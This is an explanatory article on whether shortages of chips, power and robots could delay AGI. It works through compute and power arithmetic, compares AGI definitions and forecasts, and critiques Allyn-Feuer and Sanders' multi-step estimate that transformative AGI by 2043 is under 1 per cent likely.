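# Computing power, electricity and robots as limits on when AGI arrives

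## What would it mean for a physical limit to delay AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that would match people across nearly all tasks, though definitions differ on whether physical tasks count. Progress towards it depends on ideas, but also on chips, data centres, power stations and, if physical tasks count, robots. A physical limit delays AGI when a shortage of one of these physical inputs makes it arrive later than the ideas alone would have allowed.

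Nobody knows how near such limits are. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged that the computing power behind each leading model could keep growing at its current rate until about 2030 without hitting a fundamental bottleneck in chip manufacturing or energy production. With the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, they also described a plausible scenario in which shortages of hardware, infrastructure and energy slow progress before then. They listed real-world constraints among the topics on which evidence is limited.

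A lack of training data, a loss of investor funding, new laws and voluntary pauses in training can also slow AI, but they are not physical limits. *AI in 2030* (2025), a report by the research institute Epoch AI, likewise separates investor sentiment and tight regulation from shortages of chips or energy.

### Compute and its three uses

"Compute" is the field's word for computing power, and it can mean either the hardware or the amount of calculation. The unit of calculation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip.

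Nvidia's H800, an AI chip, can at its peak perform 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, close to a thousand trillion. Real jobs run well below the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent of peak for the main stage of training. So 10,000 of these chips, working at 30 per cent of peak for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), would perform

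10,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.30 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

At $2 per chip-hour, which is within the range Denain and Wu use, the example would cost about $48 million. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, took between 1 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the example is about the right size for that model. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-4.5, its larger successor, was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days.

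Compute is used for training runs, which produce models; for experiments, which test research ideas, often at a smaller scale, before anyone commits to a large run; and for inference, which means running a finished model to do work. Popular accounts tend to leave out experiments, which is a serious omission. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data and models that were never released. These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher.

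Chips that are serving customers can't be used for research at the same time, and inference has taken a growing share of OpenAI's compute spending. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for R&D and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, based on figures shown to investors before the year ended. The split was roughly even in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI gives $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference, which puts R&D at about 60 per cent. Lennart Heim, a policy researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, mentions a similar share in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* (2026) and says companies constantly trade one use against the other.

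### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over time. A data centre that draws one gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours of energy, or 8.76 terawatt-hours. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* explains that a new data centre can demand a gigawatt of constant power, and that data centres run day and night as close to full capacity as they can to earn back what they cost.

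OpenAI has disclosed that its computing fleet drew about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The last figure is similar to the demand of 1.5 million average American homes, according to Epoch AI. All the world's AI data centres together had a capacity of about 30 GW by then, similar to the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI also cites estimates that a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot takes less energy than running a microwave oven for ten seconds.

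Most arguments about electricity and AI are about power rather than total energy. A grid has to meet demand at every moment, so a country can generate plenty of energy over a year and still have no gigawatt to spare on a hot afternoon, when air conditioning pushes up demand.

Power use also grows more slowly than compute. OpenAI's power use roughly tripled each year while its computing power quadrupled, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI, working with the Electric Power Research Institute, found that compute in the largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year, but their power only 2.2-fold. Power grew more slowly because each year leading chips became about 40 per cent more efficient and runs became 26 to 50 per cent longer, which spread the same calculation over more days. Dividing compute growth of 4.5 by 1.4 for efficiency and by 1.4 again for duration gives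 about 2.3, close to the observed growth in power.

### Which shortage binds

Suppose a company can buy enough chips next year to triple its compute, but can get only enough electricity to double it. Its compute doubles, and the surplus chips sit in their boxes. If the chip makers found a way to deliver enough for a fourfold increase, compute would still only double. Power is the binding constraint: the limit whose relaxation, with all else unchanged, would change the outcome. If the power supply could support growth of 2.5 times, compute would grow 2.5 times. If it could support fourfold growth, compute would triple and stop there, because chips would now bind. As a rule,

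growth in compute = the smaller of (growth that chips allow, growth that power allows).

When two shortages delay a project at the same time, the longer delay determines how late it is. If a shortage of chips alone would delay a project by two years and a shortage of power alone by three, and the two waits run side by side, the project is three years late rather than five. A limit can also hold back compute without delaying AGI. If the missing piece were an algorithm that nobody had thought of, more electricity would allow more compute but would not make AGI arrive sooner.

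Epoch AI applied this reasoning in 2024, when it examined power, chip manufacturing, data and delays within the training computation as separate possible obstacles to fourfold yearly growth in training compute through 2030. In April 2025 it looked at AI supercomputers. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, the leading machine in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW of power if trends continued, and Epoch AI thought the power would be harder to find than the chips or the money. By December, Epoch AI was arguing in *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) that most people overrate the power problem too.

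One input can often partly replace another, which the rule of the smaller number ignores. In the example above, if the company replaced all its chips with new ones that do 40 per cent more work per watt, the doubled power supply would support 2.8 times the original compute. Adding more of the old chips would not have helped. A company short of power at one site can also spread a training run over several, as Google DeepMind has done, or outbid other users for compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied AI developers had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so any one of them could grow for a while even if the world's supply stopped growing.

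Research itself raises the same issue, since it needs both people (or AI systems doing people's work) and compute for experiments. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asks of the various activities in research whether they are substitutes, so that more of one makes the others less necessary, or complements, so that more of one makes the others more valuable. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that lies between the extremes:

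rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If a company doubles its research labour and gets no more compute, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Under the shoe rule, it would not speed up at all if compute were already the limiting input. If the company loses half its compute, progress falls to about 73 per cent of its former rate, and the company would need some 76 per cent more labour to make up the loss. In this formula, a shortage of any input slows progress without setting an absolute limit, and the dispute is over how much it slows. The formula is a convenient approximation that becomes implausible at the extreme, where it implies that enough researchers could make up for having almost no chips to run experiments on.

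### Ceilings, lead times and prices

Some limits are ceilings that no amount of money or waiting can raise. One example is Epoch AI's "latency wall". Training proceeds in steps, each of which needs the result of the previous one, and signals take time to move within and between chips. Extra chips let each step process more data, but beyond some point they cannot make the step shorter, so a training run of a given length can include only a limited number of steps. This ceiling depends on the training method, and a different method might change it.

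A lead time is the time from the decision to build something to its first use. The median American power plant waited less than 20 months for its connection to the grid in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress, a magazine on technology and policy. Such a wait is temporary, and it need not delay anything if somebody joins the queue early enough. But suppliers have good reason not to build ahead of demand. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, could be bankrupted by a new factory without enough customers to keep it about 80 per cent busy, according to Heim. Makers of gas turbines had seen a decade of flat demand when AI companies asked for several times their output. AI companies also cannot forecast their own needs well, so firm orders come late and the lead time starts late.

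Other shortages only make progress more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the chips in a leading data centre cost about ten times as much as its power. If chips cost 10 units and power 1, tripling the price of power raises the total from 11 to 13, or 18 per cent, and a company that was ready to pay 11 will probably pay 13. Higher prices delay progress only when buyers stop paying them. Bengio and colleagues put the compute for a leading training run at about $500 million and expect the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. They warn that companies may cut back sharply if revenue disappoints.

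Companies can also pay to shorten a wait. Large gas turbines of the most efficient type take 36 to 48 months from order to operation, while smaller, simpler ones take 18 to 24. Epoch AI found a handful of cases in which small turbines derived from jet engines cost over 50 per cent more than the efficient type, and AI companies buy them anyway. This is a large part of Epoch's case that power shortages in the United States will delay data centres by "months — but not years". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has said that "every data center in the future will be power-limited". Both statements could be true, because a company can be short of power every day and still be only a few months behind where it would be without the shortage.

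### From a shortage to a later date

A physical limit would delay AGI most directly by forcing developers to do smaller training runs. Performance tends to improve by a roughly predictable amount when developers train with ten times the compute, a relationship called a scaling law. A developer with a tenth of the compute can therefore expect to forgo about that much improvement. Bengio and colleagues stress that the scaling law is an observed pattern and may not hold at sizes nobody has tried. A shortage might not shrink the final training run first, though, because that run is a small part of R&D spending and a company can protect it by cutting elsewhere. A small final run also doesn't necessarily indicate a shortage. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole, because the company's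 R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

If a company protects the final run, it cuts experiments. Researchers then can't test some of their ideas, and better algorithms arrive later. The closest look at this so far comes from inside Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the gain to AI assistance, ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress.

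This appears to support the view that experiments are not a constraint. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become faster has every reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that once this is counted, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80 per cent to less than half. On this account, Anthropic avoided a bottleneck because it could buy more compute, which a real shortage would have prevented. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders are badly placed to decide between the two accounts.

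There may also be too few running copies of a finished model. Heim points out that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, the provider needs close to a hundred times the compute. In late March 2026, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. A provider short of compute can ration use, raise prices or steer people to a smaller, weaker model. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarises an estimate from May 2026 that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than supply. It also shows that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold over one year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so counting chips can be a misleading way to measure supply. If copies stay scarce, a model able to do most jobs might do few of them, and whether AGI has then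 arrived depends on whether it is defined by what a model can do or by the work it actually does. Scarce copies would also slow research to the extent that AI systems do the research.

The last route hardly involves compute. An AI that could direct any manual job would still need many robots to do the work. A shortage of robots could therefore delay AGI even after every data centre was running, but only if the definition of AGI includes physical work. Skill is a separate obstacle, and building more robots would not remove it. In the fastest 2030 scenario that Bengio and colleagues present, AI equals or surpasses people at mental tasks but still mostly lags behind them at physical ones, because what a system learns on one physical task carries over poorly to the next.

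## Does AGI have to include physical work?

An AI that could do everything an accountant does and nothing a plumber does would be AGI under some current definitions and fall well short under others. No official body sets the definition, so forecasters choose one or reuse one from an earlier survey, and two forecast dates for "AGI" can refer to quite different machines. The definition also determines which robotics problems, if any, could delay AGI.

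### What the main definitions require

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) excludes manual work from its definition of AGI. The institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in "every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI in this sense could still arrive on time even if robot production stopped.

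Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has one question about a weaker kind of AGI and another about a stronger kind. Both questions include a Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Human yardstick | A typical college-educated person could easily do all of it | At least some people could do it |
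| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions to unmask the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns; 75th percentile on SAT mathematics | 90% average accuracy on questions from many fields |
| Further skill | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems with its first answer |
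| Physical task | None | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions |

The weaker list comes from a Metaculus question formerly titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* preserves an older wording of the stronger list, which also required at least 75 per cent in every subject. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, that minimum was gone by March 2026, but the model car requirement remained. Both questions require a single integrated system rather than a bundle of specialised programs.

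The system only has to assemble the car satisfactorily once. The robot may be slow, very expensive and the only one of its kind, and the question can even resolve if the developers credibly state that their system meets the criteria. So this kind of AGI could be delayed because robots lack skill, but not because there are too few factories to build them.

The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* uses a much more demanding definition. AI Impacts, a research group, asks published AI researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). "Every task" includes bricklaying and changing a bandage. AI Impacts also asks about the full automation of labour, which arrives when, for any occupation, "machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people. For HLMI, it tells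 respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption", and "could be built" also refers to what is feasible. The robots must therefore be capable and cheap, but nobody has to have made many of them.

For an essay contest, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defined AGI differently, as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, took this to mean systems already at work on a large scale, including robots. They inferred this from the contest's purpose, which was to assess threats to humanity's existence. The hourly cost of a superintelligent machine would hardly matter if the threat were a single catastrophic act, so they reasoned that a definition mentioning cost must concern the threat from AI doing ordinary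 work in bulk. On their reading, even warehouses that ran with almost no people would not meet the definition by themselves.

That is a demanding interpretation. The contest's wording is about what AI "can" learn to do, and Open Philanthropy also welcomed essays about related concepts such as human-level AI. But if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right about what Open Philanthropy meant, the number of robots matters as much as their skill.

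### What forecasters expect under each definition

The most recent AI Impacts figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio about the survey's fourth round. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so they predate much of the recent progress. The Metaculus figures date from October 2026.

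| Definition | Central forecast | What robotics could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | September 2027 (range: September 2026 to November 2029) | Nothing |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | November 2030 (range: March 2028 to October 2036) | Too little skill |
| HLMI (Portfolio) | 2042 | Too little skill, or too high a cost |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it comes before 2100 | Nothing |
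| Full automation of labour (Portfolio) | 2098 | Too little skill, or too high a cost |
| Contest definition (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders) | 10 to 45% by 2043, from the contest's panel | Too little skill, too high a cost or too few robots |

The central dates span 71 years, and they do not line up with how much physical work each definition requires. The institute's experts put an AGI that needs no hands some twenty years later than Metaculus users put one that has to build a model car. The institute's date is also conditional. The median expert gives only an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To reach an even chance overall, one has to go to the year by which the conditional probability is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 per cent, and that falls somewhere between the experts' median of 2050 and their 75 per cent mark of 2065. (This is approximate, because it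 combines the medians of two separate answers.)

Much of the difference must come from the non-physical requirements. Beating nine professionals out of ten in every desk-based occupation is far harder than passing four tests. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the stronger Metaculus definition both too strict and too loose. The definition includes robotics, which lags behind, but doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific insights. A system could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

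The forecasters also differ. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. In 2022, before ChatGPT, 33 superforecasters using the same definition gave a median chance of only 25 per cent that AGI would arrive by 2048.

In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 22.3 per cent said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. This definition leaves out physical work, as the Forecasting Research Institute's does, but "a wide range" of tasks is a much lower bar than "every" occupation.

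### Why subtracting the dates does not measure the robotics delay

It is tempting to take the three years and two months between the Metaculus forecasts as the time that robotics adds. But the stronger question also has a harder conversation test and a programming test. Let W be the year in which a system passes the weaker question, S the year in which one passes the non-physical parts of the stronger question, and R the year in which a robot can build the car. The stronger question resolves in the later of S and R, so

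gap between the questions = (S − W) + robotics delay,

where the robotics delay is R − S if the robot comes last and zero otherwise. If W is 2027, S is 2029 and R is 2030, the gap is three years and robotics accounts for one of them. If the robot is ready in 2028, the gap is still two years and robotics accounts for none.

The gap between the two forecasts has also changed considerably while the stronger question kept its model car requirement. In October 2025, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the Metaculus page for the weaker question, showed medians of October 2027 for the weaker question and June 2033 for the stronger one, more than five and a half years apart. Over the following year, the weaker forecast moved by about six weeks and the stronger one by more than two and a half years. Forecasters may have become more confident about robots or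 about two-hour Turing tests, but the medians don't show which. A cleaner estimate would need the same people to answer the stronger question twice, once with the car and once without it.

The 56 years between the two AI Impacts forecasts are even less use for this purpose, because both definitions include physical work. The forecasts are also in the wrong order. Occupations are made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation, yet respondents put the occupations later. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the survey researchers on the 2023 round, which had a similar gap. They did not know the cause, but thought it seemed to be the wording if the two terms refer to the same event. Mowshowitz suggests that respondents may have expected people to keep AI out of at least one job.

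AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the two questions from the 2023 round and gets a median of 2073. The survey reported 2047 for HLMI alone, and headlines usually give this earlier date.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and people checked, estimates that differences in framing shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years even under a single definition. That is several times the whole Metaculus gap. The report also found that people with similar training, using the same definition and looking at the same data, still reach very different dates.

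### Moravec's paradox

Whether a definition of AGI includes physical work matters because robots have improved more slowly than software. As early as 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but extremely hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox. It seems paradoxical because people tend to judge how hard a task is by how much effort it takes them.

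Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been under pressure to see, balance and grasp for hundreds of millions of years, and these skills now work so well that people barely notice using them. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and humans do it slowly and with many mistakes, so their performance is easier for a machine to beat.

There are also practical reasons why AI has advanced faster in abstract work than in physical work. Chess has complete written rules, but nobody can write down how to find a key at the bottom of a bag. When AI developers switched from writing rules to training on examples, abstract work had the advantage again, because the internet was already full of text and code. No archive of similar size records what fingers feel and do. Practice is also easier on a computer. A program can attempt a coding problem thousands of times and have each answer checked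 automatically, whereas someone has to clean up each time a robot drops a glass. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives similar reasons for expecting AI research to be automated before most other work: it is mainly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have unmatched data on how they do it.

Moravec's paradox has exceptions. Industrial robots have been able to weld car bodies for decades because each car arrives in the same position. Recognising objects in photographs was hard for computers until researchers trained large neural networks on labelled images in the 2010s. Moravec's observation gives a reason to expect manual work to be automated late, but it doesn't help estimate when.

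### Does intelligence itself need a body?

Bodies would matter even to the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI if thinking depends on perceiving and acting. The embodied-cognition tradition holds that it does, and that a system without perception or action will never fully understand what it is talking about. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in the 1970s that human understanding rests on bodily know-how that no set of rules can capture. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a purely symbolic machine to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where meaningless signs are defined only by other meaningless signs. He argued that at least some words must connect to the world through the senses. The roboticist Rodney Brooks put the embodied view into practice by building simple robots that reacted directly to their surroundings.

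Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, makes the narrower claim that human-level AI needs a world model, which predicts how a situation will change and how the system's own actions would affect it, so that the system can plan. He thinks text contains too little information to learn such a model from. In 2024 he compared the text in a large training set with what a four-year-old has seen. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10^7 seconds. If the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10^15 bytes, about fifty times the 2 × 10^13 bytes of text in the training set.

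If the assumed rate were a tenth as high, the ratio would fall to about six. What a person sees also changes little from one moment to the next, so there may be much less to learn from a byte of video than from a byte of text. People blind from birth receive almost none of this data and reason as well as anyone else, though they have touch, hearing and a body that moves.

Current models are a hard test of the strong form of the embodiment claim. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers make more than 60,000 evaluations of AI on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, leading models would complete most such tasks at a minimally sufficient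 quality 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030.

AI companies have gone further in their own research. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the code it was merging, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent labour for each workday of human labour. None of this work required a robot, which is very hard to reconcile with the view that a system without a body can only manipulate symbols and do nothing useful.

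The evidence does not rule out a weaker version of the claim. The models learned from text by people who had bodies, and many have trained on images as well, so they may have acquired second-hand what Dreyfus and Harnad thought a machine would lack. The evidence also favours the models, because Mertens and colleagues selected tasks that a language model could attempt, and the companies' figures are their own accounts of work that is almost entirely digital. A model can write most of the code without deciding what to build. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Such failures are poor evidence that AI needs a body, though, since there is no obvious reason why a body would help with debugging.

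Even if one of these claims is right, robots need not be in short supply. LeCun's world model could learn from video, so building it would depend on research and computing power. If a system has to act in order to learn, it would need some robots to train with, or perhaps only a good simulation. Training would take far fewer robots than doing the world's manual work, which the contest definition requires, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read it.

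## What is the fullest argument that physical limits make early AGI unlikely?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4 per cent. AGI in their sense must do physical as well as mental work at human cost or less. They consider this much harder to build than an AI that is superhuman but expensive, or one that is cheap but good at only some things. They divide the path into ten steps, estimate the probability of each assuming all the earlier steps have succeeded, and multiply these probabilities to get the chance that all ten succeed.

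| Step | Probability, given the steps above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn tasks faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
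| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The physical steps are running cost, robots, and chips and power. Together they give

0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 per cent.

The other seven steps multiply to about 9 per cent, so that would be the estimate even if computing were almost free and robots were plentiful. Physical limits reduce it to 0.4 per cent, a factor of about 23. Much of the remaining pessimism comes from the five possible derailments, which leave only a 38 per cent chance of reaching 2043 without a serious setback.

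### Running an AGI for less than $25 an hour

The 16 per cent for running cost is the lowest of the ten figures, and it depends heavily on an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. A long critical comment in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the estimate as 1 to 10 million FLOP each time a synapse fires. (A synapse is a junction between two nerve cells.) With round numbers of 10^14 synapses, each firing about once a second, the brain's work would be equivalent to

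10^14 × (10^6 to 10^7) = 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second.

Nvidia's H800 chip, running at 30 per cent of its peak, performs about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Matching the lower figure would take some 337,000 of these chips, which would cost about $670,000 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. The higher figure would cost ten times as much. Reaching $25 an hour would require computing to become 27,000 to 270,000 times cheaper, AGI to need that much less of it, or some mixture of the two. This range is in line with the running-cost step, which requires an improvement of at least five orders of magnitude (100,000-fold).

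Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider a range of possible efficiencies and a range of possible computing requirements, without assuming that AGI must do as much computing as a brain. They work out the hourly cost of each combination and add up the probabilities of those that cost less than $25, which gives 16 per cent. Including combinations that cost exactly $25 would raise the probability for this step to about 25 per cent and the final estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 per cent.

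The critic on the forum thinks the brain estimate is far too high. If it were right, matching the brain's visual system should have taken millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used, yet by 2023 computers already matched people on many measurable perception tasks. The critic also points to robots such as those of Boston Dynamics, which seem to move more competently than small animals do, with control systems that use close to one FLOP per synapse of a comparable animal. Synapses are chemically complicated, but they do much besides computing, so their complexity is weak evidence of how much they compute.

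Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer do not think AGI would require a precise simulation of neurons, and that they expect AI to surpass the brain on more and more tasks. But they expect the first AGIs to be expensive and uneven, as early versions of a technology usually are. The critic had already withdrawn part of the objection after noticing that the paper allows for AI much more efficient than the brain. The paper puts the chance of a thousandfold improvement over biology at about 20 per cent. The critic still finds this too low, because the paper's range also has to cover uncertainty about the brain itself, and because thousandfold gains in software over 20 years seem common.

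The critic has the stronger argument. If the brain's computing is only a reference point and AI may need far less, the 16 per cent figure depends on how much less, and the paper's range is narrow given how little is known about this. Later experience also counts against using the brain as a guide to cost, at least for digital work. OpenAI's research organisation could not use AI agents as heavily as it does if each one cost $670,000 an hour. But those agents cannot do every human task, and the remaining tasks may need much more computing.

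### Robots, and learning from the real world

The 60 per cent estimate for robots covers both inventing them and producing them on a large scale. It assumes the earlier steps have succeeded, so AGI already has its algorithms, learns quickly and runs cheaply. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether somebody can build robots with good enough hands, motors and sensors, make them cheap and fill the world's workplaces with them.

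A robot's purchase price need not be an obstacle, because its hourly cost depends just as much on how long it lasts. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 and works for 20,000 hours before it wears out. Leaving out repairs and electricity, it costs $2.50 an hour, a tenth of the $25 limit. If it costs $500,000 and lasts 10,000 hours, it costs $50 an hour, twice the limit, even without the computing that controls it.

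Physical work also affects the second step in the table, which gives a 40 per cent chance that AGI can learn tasks faster than people do. Sanders defends this estimate largely by pointing to the difficulty of learning in the physical world. He contrasts driving with the board games that DeepMind's program AlphaZero mastered by playing against itself. A computer can reproduce a game of Go exactly and can tell at once who has won. Simulations of roads are imperfect, real collisions are a very expensive way to learn, and people have to supervise the cars and label their data. In 2023 he observed that self-driving systems were learning more slowly than human teenagers, despite huge investment.

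The critic had already answered this argument, arguing that 10,000 copies of a system can practise at the same time and pool what they learn, and that 10,000 rounds of a one-hour task would take only about a year. People learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years and pick up unfamiliar machines in tens of hours. The critic asks why an AI with 20 years available should do worse.

Sanders agreed with nearly all of this, but he did not think that extra copies remove the need to act in the real world and wait for the results. When each attempt depends on the result of the last, the attempts have to happen one after another. He also argued that if AGI arrives in 2038, only a few years remain in which to train it for nearly every human job. He said he was open to a higher figure for this step, while Allyn-Feuer was somewhat more pessimistic.

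Their disagreement determines how much of the argument is physical. If slow feedback from the real world is the main reason for the 40 per cent, physical limits lower the probability of early AGI more than the 4.4 per cent suggests. But the case for slow feedback is much weaker for office work and research, which an AI can often practise on a computer.

### Making enough chips and electricity

An AGI that costs less than $25 an hour could still be scarce. Chip makers cut chips from wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that transformative AGI would take between about 100,000 and a billion wafers, depending on how efficient AGI and its hardware turn out to be. TSMC, which makes chips of every kind, shipped about 12 million large wafers in 2023. At that rate, the low end of the range would take three days to produce and the high end more than 80 years.

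The 46 per cent is a judgement about this very wide range. Existing factories would be enough for values near the bottom, but no plausible building programme could meet those near the top by 2043. In between, the outcome depends on how soon companies start building chip factories (fabs) and power plants, and how quickly they finish.

An example shows why cheap operation does not guarantee a large enough supply. At $2 per chip-hour, $25 pays for 12.5 chips. Suppose each AGI worker needs exactly that many, a wafer yields 60 chips, and the economy is to have 100 million such workers:

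100 million × 12.5 = 1.25 billion chips

1.25 billion ÷ 60 ≈ 21 million wafers.

That is nearly two years of TSMC's entire output at the 2023 rate. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 875 GW, about 29 times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. If each AGI needed only one chip, the totals would fall to 1.7 million wafers and 70 GW, and each worker's computing would cost $2 an hour.

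Both steps therefore depend on the same unknown, how much computing each AGI needs. A breakthrough that made AGI ten times more efficient would lower its running cost and require a tenth as many wafers and power plants. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for this in principle, because their 46 per cent is already conditional on an AGI that runs for less than $25 an hour. They also assume that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build fabs and power plants far faster than today's does. Without that assumption, their figure would be substantially lower.

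### Does multiplying ten probabilities bias the answer?

Multiplying ten probabilities usually gives a small result, whatever the subject. For the result to reach 50 per cent, the ten steps would need a geometric average of about 93 per cent. For it to reach 10 per cent, they would need about 79 per cent. The average in the paper is about 58 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ask whether their framework is therefore a trick. They defend it by arguing that every step is necessary and that each estimate assumes the earlier steps have succeeded.

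The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. In a well-known example from August 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. The calculation had an obvious weakness. A candidate who survives the first three stages has probably turned out to be stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fourth should be higher than it first looked. Trump won the nomination, though one result cannot prove that a forecast of 2 per cent was wrong.

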